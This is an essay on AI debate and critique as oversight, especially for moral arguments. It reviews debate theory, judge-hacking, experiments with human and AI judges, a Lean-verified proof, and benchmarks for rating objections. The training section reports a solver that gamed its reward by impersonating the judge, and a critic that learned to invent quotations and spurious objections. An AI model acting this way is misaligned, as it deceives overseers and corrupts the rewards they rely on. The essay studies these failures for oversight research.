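
that is, when there is some statement that H accepts. This covers the class NP, whose problems have solutions that are easy to check but may be hard to find. If Bob may reply with a statement y, Alice wins only when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

so she needs a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfectly played debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and they include perfect play in any board game with a reasonable limit on the number of moves. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

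The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake on the final question. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real systems to meet all these conditions. They also warn that when a debate involves weighing several considerations, narrowing works perfectly if the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, as the counts of primes do, but may not work otherwise. In ethics, people often disagree about whether considerations combine that way.

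### A moral argument in a debate

Someone might argue that we ought to settle space soon, even if it requires great sacrifices from people now, because it would create vastly more lives worth living. This argument assumes that such lives are good and that goods add up, so two equally good lives are worth twice as much as one.

Alice defends the argument and Bob attacks it. Bob needs to win on only one point. He could question whether settlements would survive, or whether people must make sacrifices merely because the result would be good, but he chooses to attack the claim that "goods add up".

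Alice divides the premise into two claims. The first is that more benefit is better than less for people who will exist anyway, so curing two patients is better than curing one. The second is that this also holds when the extra benefit comes from there being extra people. Bob accepts the first claim but disputes the second. He says that if new lives add to the total, then enough of them can make up for any fall in how well each person lives.

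He compares two worlds. In the first, ten billion people have excellent lives worth 100 units each, for a total of one trillion. In the second, two trillion people have lives worth 1 unit each, barely better than no life at all, for a total of two trillion. On Alice's premise, the second world is twice as good as the first, and she can't dispute the arithmetic. Derek Parfit called a result of this kind the Repugnant Conclusion.

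She can accept the result and argue that the judge should not trust any discomfort about it, because nobody can picture two trillion lives. Or she can limit her premise to excellent lives, because the settlers might live very well. Bob would then ask whether a trillion excellent lives that nobody would otherwise have lived can justify severe hardship for people who already exist. Either way, the debate has reached a question that the judge can take in at once. The debaters can describe the two worlds more vividly, but they cannot break the comparison into parts that are easier to judge, so the judge has to consult an intuition.

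If Bob had disputed the claim that settling space would create vastly more lives, the debate could have ended with a fact the judge could look up. The two might have disagreed about how many people could live near Mars, then about how much power each person would need, and finally about how much sunlight falls on a square metre at that distance from the sun. If two judges gave different figures for the sunlight, anyone could check who was wrong, but no measurement shows which judge, if either, is mistaken when they react differently to the two trillion lives.

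In a talk published by FAR.AI, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Samuel Bowman described the hope that every answer people rely on would come down to something a human "fully understood". The judge of the space debate fully understands the last question but still may not be able to say why one answer is correct. Irving and colleagues saw this difficulty in 2018, when they thought someone could easily believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They also asked whether argument would move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute raised a related worry with Quanta Magazine about the early experiments, which used questions with clearly right or wrong answers.

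The debate has still been useful, because a judge who began with a vague sense that more good lives must be better now knows what else that belief commits them to. Irving and colleagues would also let a debater win by admitting ignorance and successfully defending the admission. Bob could therefore answer that the case for settling space depends on how one judges the two worlds, and that neither side has a decisive argument about that. This may often be the most honest answer to a moral question, but Irving and colleagues recognise that debate becomes useless if "nobody can know" always wins. The judge also never hears about assumptions that Alice and Bob share, such as that space can't be settled much later.

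### Flaws that nobody can find

Even when the judge could check every final step, the debaters may be unable to find the wrong one. Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) tried the method with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated argument problem and reported that they had no fix for it.

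Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which a debater knows that a claim is false but can't find the error in the argument for it. Alice claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly check that it isn't prime, but there is no known efficient way to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. At least one of these claims is false, and Bob has to say which. He can only guess, and he will usually guess wrong.

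If the judge ruled for Bob whenever he insisted that there must be a flaw somewhere, honest debaters with long arguments would lose too. The judge also can't always demand the whole argument in checkable steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even if reasoning is short for an AI, it can be far too long to write out in steps a human can judge.

Moral arguments can be even harder. Suppose Alice defends the world of two trillion people by describing a series of small changes and claiming that each one makes the world better. Each change adds 13% to the population and lowers everyone's wellbeing by a tenth, which raises total wellbeing by nearly 2%. Many people would accept any single change. After 44 of them, the population has grown from ten billion to a little over two trillion, and each person's wellbeing has fallen from 100 units to just under 1. Bob maintains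 that the last world is worse than the first but cannot say which change was for the worse. In the example of the enormous number, he had a quick test that proved there was an error. He has no such test here, and there may be no error, in which case Alice has shown the judge something true but unwelcome.

### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the game so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim. Her reward depends on the size of Bob's error and on whether she got its direction right. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

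Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one of the nine true subclaims, his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and after another such round it is off by at most one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw she cannot find herself.

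The researchers proved that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's reward low, on average over many questions, with computing effort comparable to hers. But the computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so each round can have only a few. They also proved that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer every subclaim that could come up and her argument is stable.

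An argument is stable to degree ρ if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. (The first version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in the main theorem that the researchers have since corrected.) If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument in which every step must hold is less stable. For Alice's 44 changes, ρ is 44, so if each step has a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has up to an 88% chance of changing.

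Bob can defeat an unstable argument, even a correct one, by assigning a little doubt to every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback because they think people should distrust arguments that depend very precisely on many imprecise judgments. The rule would count heavily against Alice's 44 changes and much less against the original argument for settling space, which has only three premises. It would also count against much of moral philosophy, where long chains of argument are common.

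*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler set of rules. Bob either shows that Alice's way of dividing her claim is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to pursue. If he picks at random with suitable weights, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one in each round. Suppose there are three rounds with 99 subclaims in each. Checking everything would mean examining 970,299 final claims, but if ρ is 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie in a single debate, and a few hundred repetitions make exposure nearly certain. Honesty is also the best strategy for both debaters on every individual question, whatever the other does.

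Both sets of proofs treat human judgment as an oracle that returns the correct answer to any simple enough question. The proofs don't depend on how the oracle works, so they still hold when the last question is about two trillion barely good lives. But for such a question, "correct" means only that the verdict agrees with the judge's reactions, and Bob's probabilities become forecasts of those reactions. The protocol can stop a long argument from leading judges away from their own intuitions, but it cannot show that those intuitions are right.

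Even this weaker guarantee requires the judge to give the same answer each time. Someone who rejects the huge population when asked directly but accepts it after 44 small changes does not meet this requirement. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs without using some knowledge of how people reach their judgments.

### Judges with predictable errors

A debater may learn which mistakes a judge tends to make. Winning by exploiting these predictable errors, instead of by being right, is called judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theoretical paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, which shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

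Random errors are less dangerous because they do not consistently favour either side and tend to cancel out over repeated debates. Systematic errors do more harm because the debaters influence which question the judge finally answers. Suppose a dispute could end in any of 1,000 simple questions, and the judge would get 980 of them right. If the question were picked at random, the judge would be right 98% of the time. But a dishonest Alice can divide her claim so that the false part is something the judge wrongly believes, and a dishonest Bob can attack a true statement that the judge wrongly doubts. If they can steer the debate to one of the other 20 questions, the judge will get it wrong despite being 98% accurate overall. Voudouris and colleagues therefore consider it crucial how well judges do in the worst case that a debater can bring about.

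Such steering is plausible even on factual questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found that the dishonest debater had played to the judge's false intuition in 29% of the wrongly judged debates they analysed. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that people sided with a debater who used a biased argument in 62% of a set of 196 judgments.

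In the space debate, nobody can say for certain whether judge hacking happened. If Alice is right that people cannot grasp large numbers, Bob has won by exploiting that weakness. If she is wrong, she is trying to talk the judge out of a sound reaction. Nobody can call the judge's reaction an error without already having an answer to the question Alice and Bob are debating.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries could reduce judge hacking, since a trick that works on one juror may fail on others. Irving and colleagues had also proposed majority votes, and giving more weight to people who prove to be better judges. If 11 jurors each have a 60% chance of being right and err independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. But if a debater finds a question on which each juror has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 25% of the time, which is worse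 than a single juror.

Shared errors also limit what a larger jury can add. *SLMJury* (2026), which tested AI judges, gives a formula for the variance of a panel's error,

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)r] / K,

where K is the number of judges, ε is each one's chance of error and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, the variance shrinks as the panel grows. If r is 1, K cancels out and extra judges make no difference. Carro and colleagues saw something like this when they gave most members of an AI panel the same false belief, because majority voting preserved the error and larger panels did not help.

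When the final question calls for an intuition, a diverse jury can correct for accidents, such as one juror's tiredness or the order in which another heard the cases, but not for a limitation that everyone shares. If nobody can picture two trillion lives, choosing different jurors won't help. Jurors may also disagree because they care about different things. If seven of 12 jurors care most about total wellbeing, the jury may favour the huge population by seven votes to five, and replacing two of the seven could reverse the verdict. On a factual question, past accuracy would be a reason to trust some jurors more than others, but nobody has a record of accuracy on questions like this one. The organisers should therefore publish the vote as well as the verdict, so that readers can see how far jurors who heard the same arguments still disagreed about the last step.

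## How well do AI critics do where the right answer is known?

Researchers have mostly tested AI critics on questions with known answers, because they can then score the judge's verdicts. These questions are an easier test than moral ones, so a method that cannot help a judge decide whether a computer program works is unlikely to help anyone decide whether a kidney lottery is fair. A method that does help with programs may still fail on moral questions.

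Most of the experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer unopposed. Carro and colleagues summarise two influential experiments from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text the judges could not see, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. Kenton and colleagues removed the debaters' advantage and found that judges who heard a debate did not consistently beat judges who answered without help.

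### People as judges

Carro and colleagues published their own experiment with 507 human judges in October 2026. It covered ten developments in science and technology that few people know much about, such as supersonic airliners. Each judge chose between two statements about a detail of the topic and rated their confidence. In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words, and the judge chose again.

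The researchers also asked each judge about their beliefs on the general topic, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. For example, someone who thinks no supersonic airliner ever flew will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Because the researchers recorded these beliefs before the debate, they could distinguish the judges it persuaded from those who already knew the answer.

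Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while the judges became more confident. Debate therefore helped, but only modestly. Judges who heard both sides were still wrong more than four times in ten, compared with the five in ten expected from guessing. The debate group also started with lower accuracy than the consultancy group and finished less than nine points above it, a gap that chance could easily produce with about a hundred people in each condition.

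Another group heard a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, to test whether they had learned something general. Their accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as that of people who answered the debated question, but too close to 50% to rule out luck.

Combining several people's answers worked better. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Simple majority voting raised it from 43.1% to 62.5%. Both results come from a reanalysis of answers collected in other conditions, so they still need to be tested directly. Talking the debate over for a few minutes did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

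Weighting votes by confidence makes sense here because confident judges were right more often. The judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, about a quarter of the total, were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges. Judges of moral arguments have no such record of accuracy, so their confidence may reflect only how strongly they feel.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, a subject closer to moral controversy than supersonic airliners because people care more about it. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers. One claim, for example, was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. The judges could question the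 AI debaters, which could cite sources.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Sceptics gained about as much from debate as people with mainstream views did. But sceptics also improved with consultancy, and for them the difference between the two methods was small enough to be due to chance.

The lone consultant was persuasive whether or not it was right. When it argued for the truth, 75% of people who had started with the wrong answer ended up with the right one, and when it argued for a falsehood, 51% of people who had started with the right answer abandoned it. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions but only 8.6% of debates. An opponent's main benefit may therefore be to stop a fluent advocate from talking people out of things they already know. People who ask a chatbot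 for a moral argument and hear only one side lack that protection.

Letting judges check a few facts themselves is not a complete remedy. A judge might verify an irrelevant claim and then trust the debater who made it on everything else.

### AI models as judges

People cannot judge every argument that AI systems can write, so many of the judges would have to be AI models too. Carro and colleagues tested eight models as judges, all weaker than the debaters, and the results were mixed. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, possibly by chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop almost certainly too large to be chance. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and the larger models had probably learned most of the facts already.

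The researchers also gave some AI judges a false belief by writing it into their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before a debate and 8.1% afterwards, so the debate seems to have reinforced the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. These numbers are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if they heard good reasons, so some models may have been playing a role.

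AI judges on panels tended to conform to the majority. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges gave up right answers during discussion 16.5% of the time and wrong answers only 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels made up of different models, where outvoted judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong answers 27.8% of the time. The judges on the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of using different models from the effect of the backgrounds.

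In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a weak AI judge. A model writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. The same model, acting as critic, says whether it agrees with the solution and why. A weaker model from the same developer then decides whether the solution is right. Because the critic may agree, it behaves more like a referee than an opponent in a formal debate. Their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added competition mathematics.

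The table gives the judges' scores when they saw the solution alone, the solution with its author's defence, the solution with one critique, or a full debate with rebuttals. The scores are macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 61% of solutions are right, a judge who approves all of them is 61% accurate but scores only 0.38.

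| Task | Author and critic / judge | Solution alone | With author's defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
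| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

A critique made a large difference for the three most capable pairs of models and little or none for the others. It mostly helped judges reject wrong solutions, for example by naming an input on which a program would fail. In mathematics, every judge did worse after hearing the author's defence than after seeing the solution alone. Part of debate's advantage over consultancy in mathematics comes from undoing the harm of a one-sided defence.

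Elasky and colleagues concluded that a critic can help a judge only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. On the programming problems, the critics in the two weaker pairs were no better at this than their judges, so they had nothing to add. All the models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this did not predict which judges would benefit from a critic. Even if good philosophy is easier to recognise than to write, that may not be enough to improve moral criticism, because a critic may still tell the judge nothing that the judge could not have worked out alone.

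The judge also has to check what the critic says. In a sample of correct verdicts on the programming problems, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the solution itself in 82% of cases after hearing only the author, but in only 31% after a debate. It tended instead to summarise the two positions and choose between them. The judges in the three strongest pairs did their own checking in at least 91% of the sampled debates.

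These figures may understate how much even the stronger judges relied on the critic, because the sample included only correct verdicts. In their later post, Elasky and colleagues report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. They suspect that much of the judges' success was "rubber stamping". But some of the drop is probably because problems the critic gets wrong are also harder for the judge.

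Rebuttals added almost nothing for the pairs that benefited from a critic in the original experiments. Judges gave the same verdict with and without them at least 94% of the time. Moral arguments may well work differently, in which case one good objection might not be nearly as useful as a long exchange. If a program crashes on a particular input, no reply from its author can stop the crash. But someone defending the kidney lottery can answer a counterexample by narrowing the principle, and the judge then needs to hear whether the narrower principle works.

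These conditions are a plausible hypothesis, but the evidence comes from only five pairs of models. Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers check whether a critic outperforms the judge before relying on the critic. This check requires an answer key, so with moral arguments developers could test the critic on invalid steps and false statistics but not on counterexamples.

### What training does to the critic

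The critics in these experiments had no reward for winning. Training models on a judge's verdicts does reward winning, and may teach them to please the judge without being right.

The research group Arcadia Alignment simulated this pressure without training anything. It had a model write 50 solutions to each of 28 hard problems and examined which ones a weaker judge preferred. On programming problems, when there were more solutions to choose from, the judge found the winner more convincing, but the winner was less likely to be correct. Adding a critic removed this effect, and using the most damaging of many critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no further difference. Adding a rebuttal improved the results on code and visual puzzles but worsened them on formal proofs.

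Google DeepMind researchers used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, the judge, accepted its solution. With no critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 60% of the way through training, it did so in almost every answer. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell even as the reward went up.

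The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% when the researchers trained a critic alongside it, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when they rewarded the solver directly for correct answers. The critic added only about two points, but with it, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability matters more than the gain, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they do not know when to stop training.

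The critic itself turned out less well. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it only when the judge rejected the solution, and late in training it rarely conceded. Some of its objections identified real gaps in the reasoning, but others were quibbles about wording, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the question. A rebuttal from the solver helped in that case, though it had made no difference with the stronger judge.

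Early trials, which had no word limit, went even worse. The critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. The researchers then limited critiques to 150 words, which solved the problem but left the critic little room to explain a subtle mistake. They think debate training probably teaches the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They describe a similar result from Wells and colleagues, whose solver became more accurate while its critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

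A developer who only wants a better solver can discard such a critic after training, but someone testing a moral argument needs the critic's objections to be good, because the judge and the public will read them. A critic that has learned to quibble will find many ambiguous words to object to in any argument about fairness.

Better rewards may improve critics only slowly. In another experiment, the DeepMind researchers used the answer key to train critics. A critic rewarded for reaching correct verdicts itself learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but one rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth improved slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent. The researchers also expect AI judges to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjects without an objective answer.

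### Errors that anyone can confirm

AI critics have done best where they can prove that they have found a mistake. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding weaknesses in software, including his own. In 2026, AI models helped expose a series of bugs in the part of Lean that checks proofs. A critic can demonstrate such a bug by getting Lean to accept a proof of something false. Other people can run the example themselves, so they do not need to know who found it or why.

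Critics sometimes find mistakes in the answer key too. While working with BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Elasky and colleagues noticed that the debates kept exposing mismatches between the problem descriptions and the tests that decided whether a solution was correct. They used these mismatches to compile a corrected version of the set. People could check for a mismatch by comparing the description with the test, so they didn't need the debate's judge to settle the matter.

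Some scientific criticism works this way. The workflow that checked thousands of economics papers could flag discrepancies because the number a paper's code produces can be compared with the published one. But rerunning the code cannot show whether the researchers chose a suitable comparison group or drew too strong a conclusion. A critic who raises those objections has to persuade somebody, and so faces the same difficulties that debaters have with judges.

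### A proof that nobody had to take on trust

Mathematics now has the clearest example of checking that does not depend on persuasion. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude's help, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. No referee could have read it all, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

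Lean passes every proof through a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the kernel works properly, a mistake elsewhere in the software or by the proof's author cannot make it accept a false theorem. The communities therefore had to establish only that the formal statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis, that the files compiled, that they proved that statement, and that the kernel and other checkers accepted the proof.

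Experts had to judge the formal statement, but they had done so before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal version more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), as part of their work on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in Mathlib.

People could repeat the remaining checks on their own computers, and dozens did. Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the separately written checkers he used went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

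Understanding the proof takes much longer. Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and found no error. He also began writing a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language, with AI's help. The 22 November version was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Mathematicians could be sure that the theorem was true while still working out why.

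Claude helped to find the Riemann proof. Under the close supervision of the computer scientist Joachim Breitner, it also wrote con-leche, one of the programs that checked the proof. In a dispute about ethics, readers would have good reason to distrust an argument and a favourable review that came from the same AI. That mattered far less here, because Lean's official kernel checked Claude's formal proof that con-leche is sound, and other people's checkers also accepted the Riemann proof.

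Using independent programs still had some value. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean's developers recommend using several checkers in the hope that a bug in one will be absent from the others. Even con-leche could fail because of an error in the software that translates it into machine instructions, so Breitner used AI to write another version in a different programming language. Independent checkers are much easier to arrange than independent critics, because developers can read the programs and test them on the same proofs.

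Motives also mattered less, because a good checker will reject a false proof whatever its author intended. Some people had worried that an AI might exploit a bug in the kernel instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unless somebody asked it to, but the worry was one reason for building better checkers.

Ethics lacks several things that made this possible. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means even though no one has proved it, but the premise that patients have an equal claim to a kidney has no agreed formal version. Choosing one of its meanings would settle much of the argument about the lottery before the proof began.

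Mathematicians also accept Lean's axioms, or at least agree on what follows from them. Moral philosophers start from conflicting premises, so Lean could certify one proof that hospitals should hold a kidney lottery and another that they should not.

A proof checker could still help moral philosophers by making them state their premises. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so an author could not leave out an assumption the conclusion needs. But people would still have to decide whether to accept the listed assumptions. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to agree on one short statement and three familiar axioms, and computers could check the other 17 million lines. A moral argument may have only three or four steps, and most of the dispute is about the premises.

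## How well do AI models criticise moral and philosophical arguments?

Nobody has a verified answer to moral problems such as the kidney lottery, so researchers mostly test critics of moral arguments by comparing them with human experts. The tests cover writing objections, rating somebody else's objections, and answering objections. People are often better at one of these than another. Most of the evidence about models concerns rating, because once experts have scored a set of objections, researchers can compare every new model's ratings with those scores.

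### How experts score an objection

Much of this evidence comes from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the dataset that contains the Aunt Dahlia argument. In the first version, from September 2025, Cooper and colleagues rated 951 objections to 442 texts on subjects such as ethics, politics and the philosophy of mind. AI models wrote about half of the objections. An expert usually took 5 to 15 minutes to rate even a short objection.

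Each objection gets seven scores between 0 and 1. Centrality measures how much of the position would fail if the claims under attack were false, and strength measures how far the objection refutes those claims. Correctness is the share of the objection's own statements that are true. Clarity measures whether a patient reader can work out what the objection means. The other three scores are for padding, whether the objection sticks to a single issue, and overall quality.

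Raters often can't tell whether a weak objection lacks strength or centrality. Suppose someone objects that patients can't plan their lives around a kidney lottery, and that being able to plan is extremely important. One rater might treat the whole case for the lottery as the target, and give a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.1 because the objection barely damages that case. Another might treat the idea that patients could plan ahead as the target, and give a strength of 1 and a centrality of 0.1 because the objection completely refutes that idea but little depends on it.

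The two raters agree on how much the objection weakens the argument, but they split that effect differently between strength and centrality. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.1 for both raters, so someone who fully accepted the case for the lottery should lose about a tenth of that confidence. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so often that they compare raters and models only on the product.

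Their scoring rules also settle some questions that a judge of moral arguments would otherwise have to decide each time. A critic who makes one sound point and nine bad ones gets the same product as one who makes only the sound point, but loses marks for correctness. Reporting that most philosophers reject a view earns nothing for strength. An objection scores lower for strength if the author could avoid it with a small, obvious change, so the case of the man with cancer would not get full marks against the lottery. If a text has two equally plausible readings, an objection has to work against both to score well.

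### How closely the experts agree

Emery Cooper, the dataset's main rater, scored almost every objection, and other researchers scored some of the same ones. On 209 objections, Caspar Oesterheld's scores differed from hers by an average of 0.139, on a measure that gives half its weight to the overall score. Two other experts' scores differed from hers by about as much. Scores from GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed from hers by 0.208.

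In a stricter test, four to six experts independently rated up to 52 objections, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Before the discussion, each expert's scores differed from the group's eventual average by between 0.081 and 0.127. Afterwards, they differed by between 0.058 and 0.069, while GPT-5's differed by 0.169. The experts had agreed to change a score only for reasons to do with the objection. But people who talk for that long may also converge for social reasons, so the scores from before the discussion are a safer guide to how well experts agree. Even on those scores, every expert was closer to the group's average than GPT-5 was, although each expert's own scores had helped to set that average.

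The experts' largest disagreements were usually about what a text or an objection meant. These disagreements were especially common with objections by AI models. A model sometimes made a good point and then showed in the next sentence that it had not understood it. The raters had to decide how much credit to give for a point that seemed to be correct by accident.

### Models as raters

Cooper and colleagues also tested whether models could correctly rank objections to the same position. If an expert had scored two objections 0.9 and 0.2, a model that preferred the second had an error of 0.7 for that pair, and a model that preferred the first had an error of zero. Misordering two nearly equal objections therefore added little to a model's error.

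On this measure GPT-5 was the best model of 2025, with an average error of 0.080, slightly less than half the 0.173 for random ordering. Claude Opus 4.1 had an error of 0.090, and the weakest models did no better than chance.

Letting models reason before answering made little difference. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and most such differences were small enough to be due to chance. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers mainly train models to reason about mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that this training does not carry over to philosophy.

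Claude Opus 4 made one of its largest errors on the Aunt Dahlia argument. It gave an overall score of 0.9 to the hasty objection that the first premise, about what Aunt Dahlia believes, already contains an "ought". Three experts scored the same objection between 0 and 0.05.

The model correctly described the premise as a statement about a belief, which should have ruled out its objection. But it then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and called this a well-known fallacy. The objection resembles a good one, because people who try to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone often hide an "ought" in a premise. In this argument, however, the "ought" is hidden in the second premise. A judge that made the same mistake would still reject a bad argument, but would tell the author to repair the wrong premise.

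Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing a model a few examples first could make it reason more thoroughly, which prevented some but not all of these failures.

Newer models rate objections better. By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 1,461 objections to 560 texts. It now makes up 60% of a broader score described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Questions about decision theory, the study of rational choice, make up another 20%, and tests of consistency make up the rest. In one such test, the researchers ask one copy of a model for the probability that a claim is true, and another copy for the probability that this claim and a second one are both true. The second probability should never be higher than the first.

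Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index in August 2026, at 73.6 out of 100. The researchers estimate that the best achievable score is about 91. Scores had risen at a roughly constant rate since late 2024.

The index mixes several abilities, so LMCA's own score is a better guide to how well a model rates objections. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, this score is the correlation between a model's overall marks and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The estimated ceiling is about 85, because experts do not agree perfectly with one another. The best models were still well below it in August 2026, and Cooper and colleagues loosely predicted that they would start to reach it about a year later. A model at the ceiling would rate objections much as these experts do, and would probably share any blind spots they have in common.

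### Training a judge on expert ratings

One way to get a better judge is to train a model on the experts' scores. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes doing this with Qwen 3.6-27B, a Chinese open model. The researchers trained it to give each objection a single digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning first, then tested it on objections it had not seen. They repeated this with five different splits of the data. Training closed about half the gap between the original model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

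Most of the improvement came from recognising bad objections. One test set included 100 objections that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before training, the model rated 29% of the AI-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none of them that highly. The gap suggests that the model, before training, overrated objections written in fluent AI prose. Another possible cause is that earlier AI judges had helped to choose which AI objections went into LMCA, so the dataset may contain unusually many that models rate too highly.

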